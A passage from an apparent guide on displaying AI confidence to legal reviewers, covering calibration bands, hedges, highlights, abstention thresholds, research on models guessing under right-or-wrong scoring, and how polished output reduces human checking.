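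The invented firm shows why. Say a reviewer accepts 80% of risk assessments that carry no hedge and 40% of those that do, whether or not they are right. In a week with 200 risk assessments, of which 60 are wrong, the firm can place 60 hedges well or badly:

| Hedged assessments | AUROC of the hedge | Wrong ones accepted (of 60) | Right ones accepted (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 48 | 112 |
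| 60 at random | 0.50 | 41 | 95 |
| 30 wrong and 30 right | 0.64 | 36 | 100 |
| All 60 wrong ones | 1.00 | 24 | 112 |

Random hedges make the reviewer reject 7 more wrong assessments and 17 more right ones, so they only make her more suspicious in general. Hedges with an AUROC of 0.64 make her reject 12 more of each. That may be worthwhile if rejecting a right assessment means checking the contract for 20 minutes and finding that the assessment was fine, but it isn't if she replaces right assessments with her own guesses.

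### Numbers and bands

A percentage is the most informative format, but readers may disagree about what it means. Fregosi and colleagues chose the labels "high", "medium" and "low" partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. Percentages can also suggest finer distinctions than 200 marked risk assessments can support.

Bands avoid this. Suppose the firm sorts its 200 audited risk assessments into three bands by the assistant's confidence:

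| Band | Assessments | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 77 | 86% | 77% to 91% |
| Medium | 70 | 46 | 66% | 54% to 76% |
| Low | 40 | 17 | 43% | 29% to 58% |

These bands have an AUROC of 0.71, so they would tell a reviewer a good deal more than the overall figure of 70% right.

The labels are less satisfactory, because a "high" risk assessment is right 86% of the time, while the average clause summary is right 90% of the time. If the firm also sorted clause summaries into bands, a "medium" summary could easily be more reliable than a "high" risk assessment, and a reviewer who moved between the two would misread one of them. The firm can define the bands by accuracy across all task types, so that "high" always means, say, at least 95% right, and accept that no risk assessment will qualify. Or it can replace the label with the past results: "Of 40 past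 assessments with confidence like this, 23 were wrong." Reviewers would then not need a separate explanation of the band. None of these experiments tested such a line against a plain "low".

Using even fewer bands can help. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) explain how people can make better decisions with less information. Suppose a lender should approve any loan with at least a 50% chance of repayment. One loan officer gives the AI's score too little weight and approves a typical application only if the score is 70% or more, so he wrongly turns down loans scored between 50% and 70%.

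Now suppose he sees only whether the score is above or below 50%, so a loan at 55% looks the same to him as one at 95%. If loans above 50% are repaid 80% of the time on average, that is enough to persuade him to approve them all. This message is true, unlike exaggerated confidence, and although it gives him less information than the full score, it leads him to the decision that the full score should have led him to.

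In Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, the best single cut-off is close to the point where someone relying only on the AI's score would change their decision. They tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether approval or refusal, so that point was 50%. One group had no AI, one saw the full score, and the other three saw only whether the score was above their group's cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

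The group with the 50% cut-off made the most accurate decisions. It beat the group with the full score by 4 percentage points and the group without AI by 6. It was also about 7% faster than the group with the full score. The groups with 30% and 70% cut-offs did worse, so the benefit must have come partly from where the cut-off was set and not only from a simpler display.

People also differed in how they used the AI. Men gained nearly four times as much from it as women, though both did about equally well without it, and less experienced specialists gained more than those with longer careers. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from a statistical model that choosing a cut-off for each person from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points on average. To set these cut-offs, a firm would need many marked decisions from each reviewer.

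The loan experiment's result may not apply to legal work. In that experiment, the specialist's own reading of the application added nothing to the prediction beyond the AI's score, so the best policy was to follow the score, and the coarse version made people do that more consistently. A lawyer who opens the contract can find things the assistant missed, so pushing her towards its answer could make her decisions worse.

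The firm can still borrow the idea of drawing the line where the reviewer's action should change, which in its case is the choice between a full check and a light one. Suppose a full check takes $c$ minutes and always finds the error, and accepting a wrong assessment costs $L$ minutes of later work on average. If the chance that the assessment is right is $p$, the full check is worth doing when

$$(1-p)L > c \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

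With a 20-minute check and an average loss of 100 minutes per error (most errors are minor), the line is at 80%. The "high" band is above it, but its interval runs from 77% to 91%, so the firm should check more cases before relying on this. "Medium" and "low" are both below the line. If the reviewer would do the same full check for both, the firm can merge them and show two bands. Merging lowers AUROC from 0.71 to 0.67, but the lost detail wouldn't have changed what the reviewer did. If "low" assessments go to a senior lawyer, the firm needs all three bands.

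### Hedges in the text

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but this looks like a high risk" shows uncertainty in the text the reviewer is already reading. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues summarise, such hedges made people less confident in an AI's answers and led them to accept fewer of them. Accepting fewer answers improves decisions only if most of the rejected answers are wrong. Later summaries of the experiment disagree about whether people's final answers became more accurate, so it is weak evidence that hedges improve decisions.

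Models seldom ask or hedge when they should, so the assistant's own wording is an unreliable source of hedges. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%, and both usually went ahead even when they were most uncertain. The firm would do better to have its software add a hedging phrase based on the corrected confidence signal. Two or three fixed phrases would be enough, each with its own measured accuracy. If the assistant varied its wording freely, a reviewer would have to guess whether "probably" was more or less certain than "it appears that".

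Fixed phrases may still mean different things in different languages. Rathi and colleagues asked models to answer the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to express certainty or doubt in each answer. GPT-4o's wording followed the conventions of each language. Most of its expressions in Japanese were weak, such as "I think", while 80% of those in Mandarin were strong, compared with 42% in English. When it used strong wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

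The researchers also showed bilingual speakers difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. They were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because hedges are so common in polite Japanese that they carry less warning. The extra hedging in the models' Japanese answers therefore didn't reduce the risk of over-reliance.

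If the firm opened an office in Tokyo, it couldn't translate "I'm not sure" and expect the same effect. It would have to measure how often Japanese-speaking reviewers accept hedged assessments and choose its phrases accordingly. The effect of a count such as "23 of 40 wrong" depends less on conventions of polite speech, though Rathi and colleagues tested only words, not counts.

A hedge inside the text also causes a problem when a reviewer pastes the assessment into a memo. The reviewer either sends "I'm not sure" to the client or deletes it, which removes the warning for the next person who reads the memo. A band in a separate field stays with the file.

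### Highlighted passages

If one of ten statements in a clause summary is wrong, a highlight can direct the reviewer to it, but a single confidence signal for the whole summary can't. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports a field experiment in which researchers from MIT and Accenture tested highlighting on business research professionals. Participants wrote two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

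One group saw the draft without highlights. A second group saw statements that might be untrue highlighted in orange, and information the draft should have included shown below it in blue. A third group saw both of these, plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and reliable sources.

People without highlights missed 31% more errors on the first summary than people with them, and 10% more on the second. The difference was larger for omissions:

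| Highlighting | Omissions found | Time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Likely errors and omissions, and likely correct text | 48% | 43% longer on the first summary, 61% on the second |

Marking text that was probably correct took up people's time without helping them find more omissions. The firm should therefore highlight only suspected problems. It should also list suspected omissions, because nothing in a fluent summary would remind a reviewer of a missing termination clause.

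These highlights were better than most firms could produce. The researchers made them with a combination of algorithms and human work to mock up a future tool. An assistant that highlighted passages based on its own confidence would put some highlights in the wrong places, and the hedges in Poelitz and colleagues' experiment show how quickly the benefit can disappear.

Reviewers may also skip text that isn't highlighted. The researchers planted some errors without highlights, but the article doesn't report separately how many of these errors participants caught. The firm can test for this problem by planting its own errors in both highlighted and unhighlighted text. If reviewers catch fewer errors in unhighlighted text than they did before highlights were introduced, the highlights are doing harm that the overall results may not show.

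Participants who had seen highlights were no more likely to say that they knew what errors to look for, and their stated trust in language models didn't change, so their opinions would not have revealed any of this.

### Choosing a format

The firm can choose a format for each task type in this order.

1. **Check that the signal ranks answers.** Calculate its AUROC on audited outputs of that type. In the experiments above, a signal at about 0.55 didn't improve decisions, while signals between 0.75 and 0.78 helped readers in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation. Nobody has established where between those figures a signal becomes worth showing. If the firm can't measure AUROC, it should show only the track record. This is the case for its dates, because an audit with one wrong date can't show whether the signal ranks wrong dates lower.

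2. **Correct the figures for that task type.** Don't leave an inflated figure in place with a warning beside it.

3. **Decide what the reviewer should do at each level.** The options might be a light check, a full check or a senior lawyer. If she would do the same thing whatever the signal, leave it out.

4. **Use one band for each action.** Draw the lines where the action should change, and make sure each band has enough marked answers to show which side of the line it is on. Show a percentage only if reviewers need finer distinctions, for example to decide which of 40 doubtful assessments to open first, and the firm has enough data to support them.

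5. **Label the bands with results.** Give the number right or wrong among past outputs in the band, so that the same word doesn't stand for different error rates on different task types. Put a label on every output of that type, including those with high confidence.

6. **For long outputs, try highlights.** They suit clause summaries, where an error usually sits in one statement, better than risk assessments, where the overall rating may be wrong although every sentence is accurate. Highlight suspected errors and list suspected omissions, and leave the rest plain.

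7. **Use hedges only where there is no room for a separate field,** such as a spoken answer or a chat window. Fix the phrases in advance and test them in each language.

8. **Try the format on work with known answers.** Give some reviewers the new display and others the old one, and compare their over-reliance, their under-reliance and the time they take. If the new display makes reviewers reject right and wrong outputs more often by about the same amount, it has only made them more cautious, and the firm should go back to the first step and look for a better signal.

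## Deciding when the system should not answer

In the firm's audit, only 43% of the risk assessments in the "low" band were right. The assistant could show these assessments with a warning, or give no rating and pass the contract to a lawyer. Passing the case on is called abstention, and the share of cases the assistant still answers is called its coverage. The firm has to set a minimum probability that an answer is right, below which the assistant abstains.

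### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong risk assessment costs the firm 9 units if a reviewer accepts it, and a lawyer's time to do the assessment from scratch costs 1 unit. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the reviewer accepts everything, showing it costs $9(1-p)$ on average. That is less than the cost of handing the case over when

$$9(1-p) < 1 \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{8}{9}$$

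So the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 89%. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to classify a case.

The threshold is lower if reviewers catch some of the errors. Let $r$ be the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches, and suppose a caught error costs 1 unit because a lawyer then does the assessment. A wrong answer now costs $r + 9(1-r)$ on average, so the assistant should answer when

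$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{r + 9(1-r)}$$

The threshold is 80% if the reviewer catches half the errors and 62% if she catches 80% of them. If the time spent on each check is worth 0.2 units, the numerator of the fraction falls from 1 to 0.8, and the two thresholds rise to 84% and 69%.

Lawyers will also get some share $q$ of the cases they take over wrong. Handing over a case then costs $1 + 9q$, and the threshold for a reviewer who accepts everything falls to $8/9 - q$, or 74% if $q$ is 15%. The firm should measure $q$ on the cases the assistant actually hands over, because those are likely to be harder than average.

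Costs also differ between task types. If a wrong filing date costs 99 times as much as reading the date by hand, the accuracy threshold for dates is about 99%. The assistant gets 98% of dates right, so they shouldn't go out unchecked, even though they are its most accurate work.

A threshold works only if a given confidence score means the same accuracy on every type of task. In the earlier example, answers marked "95%" were right 99% of the time on dates but 75% of the time on risk assessments. With a threshold of 89%, the assistant shows all of these answers. Showing a hundred of those risk assessments would cost 225 units in accepted errors, compared with 100 units for handing them all over. The assistant can also withhold answers it should show. Suppose an accepted error in a clause summary also costs 9 units, and summaries marked "85%" are right 97% of the time. The assistant then withholds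 them at a cost of 1 unit each, when showing them would cost 0.27 each on average. The firm therefore has to correct the scores for each task type before it applies a threshold.

### Error rate against coverage

To see what a threshold does, the firm can sort its audited answers by confidence and plot the error rate among the most confident ones against coverage, the share of questions the assistant would answer. If the confidence signal were useless, the error rate for risk assessments would stay at 30% at any coverage. A perfect signal would rank every correct answer above every wrong one, so the error rate would be zero up to 70% coverage and then climb to 30% at full coverage.

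The firm's three confidence bands give three points on the real curve. The last three columns show the total cost of the 200 assessments in units, assuming that checks are free and the lawyer is always right.

| Bands answered | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld | Cost if reviewer catches no errors | Cost if she catches half | Cost if she catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
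| None | 0% | – | 100% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| High | 45% | 14% | 45% | 227 | 175 | 144 |
| High and medium | 80% | 23% | 12% | 373 | 225 | 136 |
| All | 100% | 30% | 0% | 540 | 300 | 156 |

If the reviewer accepts everything, the cheapest policy is for the assistant to answer no risk assessments. If she catches half the errors, it should answer those in the high band, and if she catches 80%, it should answer those in the medium band as well. A firm that aimed for a fixed error rate, such as 10%, would miss how the best policy depends on the reviewer, because the curve doesn't show which of the possible combinations is worth choosing.

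### The price of abstaining

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is true, but a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones.

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to estimate how many right answers a system would have to discard to reduce its errors. Right answers tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but the two overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.71. They adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so any loss came from the overlap. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range for factual questions, the same cut would still mean discarding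 about 28%. The loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above, well beyond any method they found for such questions.

The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Per 100 questions, the system gives about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers a reviewer sees are wrong. Under the score distributions Yona and colleagues used, cutting this figure to 5% would mean discarding well over 90% of the right answers. Anyone who promises a 5% error rate should therefore say whether it is a share of all questions or only of those answered.

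The firm's bands also have an AUROC of 0.71, and using them to decide when to answer withholds a similar share of right answers. Answering only in the high band cuts wrong answers from 30% to 6.5% of all 200 cases and withholds 45% of the right ones. But that share depends on the starting error rate and on where the scores overlap, so the firm can't work it out from AUROC alone. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve and comparing systems at the same error rate. Otherwise a supplier can claim fewer errors after an update that only made the model decline more often.

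### Hedging instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that an unsure model should still answer, but word the answer to match its own uncertainty, an approach they call faithful uncertainty. They measure that uncertainty by how often repeated answers contradict the first one. If 40% do, the model's confidence in the first answer is 60%, and the wording should leave a reader about 60% sure of it. If 60 of 100 such answers are right, abstaining avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers that hedging would keep.

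Models are not yet good at matching their wording to their confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on Yona and colleagues' measure, where 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

Even perfect hedging leaves the reviewer to work out which answers are wrong, because all 100 carry the same degree of doubt. At the firm's costs, a hedged answer is worth showing instead of handing over only if the hedge makes her catch enough of the errors. If checking were free, she would have to catch more than 76% of the wrong assessments in the medium band and more than 91% in the low band. When Poelitz and colleagues hedged all the wrong placements in their puzzle task and no others, participants still rejected only 64% of them. Lawyers who can open the contract may do better, but the firm would have to test that.

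Confident errors also remain, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove. In the earlier case of the missing amendment, a model whose wording matches its confidence would still give the old end date without a hedge.

Yona and colleagues also answer objections to the plan. Some people say that users prefer decisive answers, and Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be confined to one date or one line of code. Others hope that better methods of reading a model's internal state will separate true answers from false ones. Yona and colleagues think the search is worthwhile, but they doubt that models hold a single representation of truth that covers every rare fact. They also acknowledge that a fixed set of training examples that teaches a model to say "I'm not sure" about particular facts becomes wrong if the model later learns those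 facts.

Sometimes the assistant should ask for missing information instead of hedging or handing over the case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, a 2026 paper on medical models, distinguishes asking for more information about a patient from passing the patient to a clinician. If a contract mentions an amendment that isn't in the file, asking for the amendment is more useful than giving a hedged date and costs less than having a lawyer do the whole assessment.

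### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers' tests encourage models to answer too often. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

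*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, shows how misleading accuracy alone can be. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, with 21% right compared with 16%, but it got 77% wrong and hardly ever declined. GPT-5-mini got 21% wrong and declined the rest.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The average score for answering is

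$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The firm's threshold of 8/9 corresponds to a penalty of 8, because a right answer saves the 1 unit that a handover would have cost, and an accepted error costs 8 units more than a handover.

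The later version tests whether such scoring would reward a simple fix. Four leading models of early 2026 answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lost some right answers. GPT-5's score under ordinary right-or-wrong marking fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared about that score would drop the fix. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the fix raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Without the fix, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so declining every question would have scored higher.

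These results support the claim that right-or-wrong marking discourages abstention. They don't show that changing the tests would change the models, because nobody in the experiment trained a model on the new scores.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Telling the assistant to answer only when it is at least 89% sure may not solve the firm's problem. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this kind of instruction on 12 versions of small open models, using trivia questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

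But the threshold itself had almost no influence on whether the models abstained. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 points. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points. On 40% of the questions, one model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, the threshold barely affected whether they answered.

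Larger models may follow such instructions better. The four larger models in the later version of Kalai and colleagues' work abstained more as the threshold rose, though not nearly enough. A model can abstain often without applying the threshold. The firm can test for this by running the same contracts at several thresholds and checking whether the assistant declines more often as the threshold rises.

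Applying the threshold outside the model is safer. The assistant always produces an answer and a confidence score, and the firm's software corrects the score and withholds the answer if the corrected score is too low. In Moon's tests, this method beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when the correction came from the same questions. When Moon took the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the line at 75%. The firm would run the same risk if it applied a correction from clause summaries to risk assessments.

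### How often current models abstain

Newer models are much better at declining questions they can't answer, at least on one test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) consists of factual questions about law, health, software and other fields. Right answers raise a model's score, wrong ones lower it and there is no penalty for declining, so a model that gets equal numbers right and wrong scores 0. The best models scored only slightly above 0 when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

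The test also measures a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. On the first version, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, so it nearly always guessed when it didn't have the right answer. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%.

This rate is easy to mistake for an ordinary error rate. Carbon's two figures imply that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Their scores are only 8 points apart because the test subtracts one point for each error, which suits a threshold of 50%. Under the firm's costs, if the reviewer accepts everything, Carbon would save about 22 units per 100 such questions compared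 with handing them all to a lawyer, while Fable 5.1 would add about 108 units. A firm that chooses a model by its abstention score should redo the calculation with its own costs.

Other test results are less favourable. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for the most cautious model. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether the right answer was available.

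Even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain. *EARS* (2026) cites this result from AbstentionBench, a test with many kinds of unanswerable question.

### What people do with the cases they receive

Calculations like the ones above usually assume that a person who receives a case will handle it as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur in any combination and each have their own treatment. They did three cases alone and then six with an AI that rated the likelihood of each cause. For half of the clinicians, the AI withheld its harmful predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

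The results below cover the predictions that the researchers had picked out as harmful:

| | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed far more needed treatments than they did alone. Overall accuracy recovered only partly, though the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. The AI was also better at abstaining than any real system, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. (They deliberately included a few correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld.)

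Before their first case with the AI, the clinicians who would see this message had to confirm that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative for the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison is exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

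The problem may be smaller when the AI withholds its whole output. In Bondi and colleagues' study of a conservation task, people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. Jabbour and colleagues report that deferral reduced the harm from a poor AI.

A risk assessment that covers liability, termination and data protection is more like the medical cases. If the assistant rates the first two and leaves out data protection, a reviewer may conclude that data protection poses no risk. The firm could show "Data protection: not assessed" with an empty field that the reviewer has to fill in, or hand over the whole contract to her. Neither study tested a compulsory field, so the firm should compare lawyers' errors on handed-over work with their errors on similar contracts without the assistant. If $q$ is 25% instead of 15%, the threshold falls from 74% to 64%.

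### Whether reviewers trust the remaining answers too much

Even when the assistant declines its doubtful cases, 14% of the risk assessments in the high band are wrong, but a reviewer may assume that the remaining answers are safe. If she catches half of these errors, answering only the high band costs 175 units, as in the table above. If she checks less carefully because the assistant abstains on doubtful cases, and catches only 20% of the errors, the cost rises to 206 units, which is more than the cost of handing over all 200 contracts.

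No direct evidence shows how likely this is. Jabbour and colleagues' main analysis covers only the harmful predictions, so it doesn't show whether clinicians trusted the others more. Cabrera and colleagues' participants tended to rely more on items without a warning note, which is consistent with this. The firm can find out by comparing over-reliance on high-band assessments before and after it introduces abstention.

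Seeing an AI's answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong.

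In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while people who could ask the AI declined 3% of the time. Results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, with 35% declining without AI and 1% with it. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have abandoned right answers for the AI's wrong ones. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

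Financial incentives helped a little in another experiment, where some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder before every question. Among people with AI, the incentives raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8% and the share they got right from 11% to 16%. They still lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people with the same incentives and no AI lost about half a cent.

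An AI that is nearly always wrong is an extreme case, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. The firm's low band is closest to this extreme, since most of the assistant's ratings there are wrong. A junior reviewer who would otherwise have passed a low-band contract to a senior lawyer may adopt the assistant's rating instead, even if it is hedged. If she couldn't work out the right rating herself, the assistant should give her none and send the contract straight to the senior lawyer.

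## What polish and deliberate roughness do to checking

The answers the assistant shows tend to look equally polished, whether they are dates with a 2% error rate or risk assessments with a 30% error rate. Polish means any fluency, formatting or length that doesn't make the content more correct.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research papers written with AI, points out that polished prose once suggested that the author had at least spent time on the presentation. Suppose half of a firm's junior lawyers are careful, and that careful ones hand in clean drafts 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. Then 75% of clean drafts come from careful lawyers. If an AI tidies every draft, the figure falls to 50%, and reviewers can no longer use a draft's cleanness to tell whether a careful lawyer wrote it. Reviewers who learned their habits earlier may still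 give clean drafts the benefit of the doubt.

### The Atlassian experiment

The most direct test of this is a 2026 experiment by the Teamwork Lab at Atlassian, which sells teamwork software. The lab asked 903 office workers to review a colleague's proposal to reduce IT support requests by building a self-help website. The lab had planted two flaws in the proposal. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by site visits instead of the number of support requests.

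Each reviewer saw one of three versions. The first was unpolished. In the second, an AI had polished the draft, which Atlassian defines as fixing grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. The third was the polished draft with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

Reviewers of the polished draft were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw than reviewers of the unpolished one, and 15% less likely to flag the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback.

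The readers spent 62% more time on the polished draft and read it 31% more slowly, so they didn't miss its flaws by skimming. If both figures describe the same reading, the polished draft was also at least a tenth longer, and extra length alone can make readers more confident in a text. A firm that logs how long reviewers keep a document open therefore learns little about how well they check it.

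With the label, the share of reviewers who thought the polished draft was close to final fell from 37% to 21%, compared with about 15% for the unpolished draft, and reviewers were as willing to criticise it as the unpolished draft. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish. But the label came with the request for feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and the request may account for most of the change.

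The result has other limits. The drops are relative, so "22% less likely" could mean a drop from 50% to 39% or from 10% to 8%. With about 300 people per version, the larger drop would be good evidence, but the smaller one could easily be chance. The study used only one document, and neither flaw was a false statement. Reviewers could find both flaws by thinking about the plan, whereas finding a wrong date means opening the contract. A language model coded the written answers, and the company published the results itself.

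The draft also came from a colleague. Reviewers were 1.7 times as likely to say that the author of the polished version had put in a lot of effort, and some may have held back criticism out of politeness. People have less reason to be polite about an assistant's work, so the effect could be smaller for AI output.

Polish made little difference to managers or to people aged 46 and over, but reviewers under 30 and entry-level staff found far fewer flaws in the polished draft. With three age groups and three versions, each combination had only about 100 people on average, so this pattern is less certain than the main result. If it holds, the law firm should worry most about its junior reviewers, who probably do most of the checking.

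### Polished output in ordinary use

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. An AI model classified 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January 2026. Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool, in 12% of them. In these conversations, people checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often than in the others, pointed out missing context 5.2 points less often, and asked Claude to explain its reasoning 3.1 points less often.

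People questioned Claude's reasoning less when it made artifacts, though they were no less involved. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the work. Across the whole sample, people who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning, so one would have expected more questions about artifacts.

The finding is only a correlation, and Anthropic gives other explanations. People may ask for artifacts when facts matter less, such as when designing a screen, or they may check the work somewhere else. A lawyer who copies a draft into a word processor and compares it with the contract would count as not having checked it. The result is consistent with Atlassian's but is weak evidence about the cause.

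### Clumsy wording and wrong meaning

Research on machine translation suggests that clumsy wording is a poor warning of problems, even if polish hides them, because readers react more to bad wording than to wrong meaning.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, ran a pilot study with 89 people. Each read five machine translations of news passages and saw a human translation after each one. The fourth machine translation was good for one group, clumsy for another, and smooth but misleading for the third. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation. It fell by only 0.21 after the misleading one, not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Trust in the misleading passage itself did not fall when people saw the human version.

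The study used only one example of each kind of error. People were also partly right to distrust the clumsy passage, since half of those who had understood all the other passages misread it. Because the researchers didn't test whether people had understood the human translation, some may never have noticed that the machine had misled them. Trust in the system recovered as soon as people saw another good translation, so one clumsy passage did not make them wary of the next.

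Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, followed this up with 452 visitors to a language museum. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building. For each of four messages, they read the Spanish and an English translation, chose which of two pictures the message described, and learned whether they were right. Two of the translations contained errors. For some visitors these were clumsy but harmless, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others saw errors of meaning that were harmless or that pointed to the wrong picture.

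Visitors who spoke Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed the clumsy wording but not the wrong meanings. Those who knew none noticed neither, even though native English speakers had spotted the clumsy wording in a pretest. Visitors with some or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the errors were misleading, but the type of error had no significant effect on anyone's confidence.

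Afterwards, visitors rated how willing they would be to use the translator again. The average was 2.81 out of 5 after clumsy but harmless errors and 2.90 after misleading ones, not a significant difference. It was 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning. Clumsy wording therefore hurt people's willingness to use the translator again about as much as errors that sent them to the wrong place.

Polishing the assistant's summaries would remove the clumsy wording that half-informed reviewers notice but leave the wrong meanings they miss. Keeping the clumsy wording would not help them find those wrong meanings either. In the museum, only knowing Spanish helped people find them, and reviewers would similarly need to be able to read the contract.

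The speed at which text appears can change what people think of it. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) showed 297 people AI continuations of stories and business documents. The text appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute in backwards or random order, and the researchers matched texts to speeds at random. They expected no effect on how people rated the quality of the writing, but people gave the highest ratings to text that appeared in normal order at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read. Text that appeared in backwards or random order got the lowest ratings and seemed less trustworthy.

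The effect on quality ratings was small, about 2% of the variation, and the study measured impressions instead of checking. One participant said slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power" and so seemed more accurate. The firm can avoid the problem by showing each output all at once.

### Whether hard-to-read text makes people think

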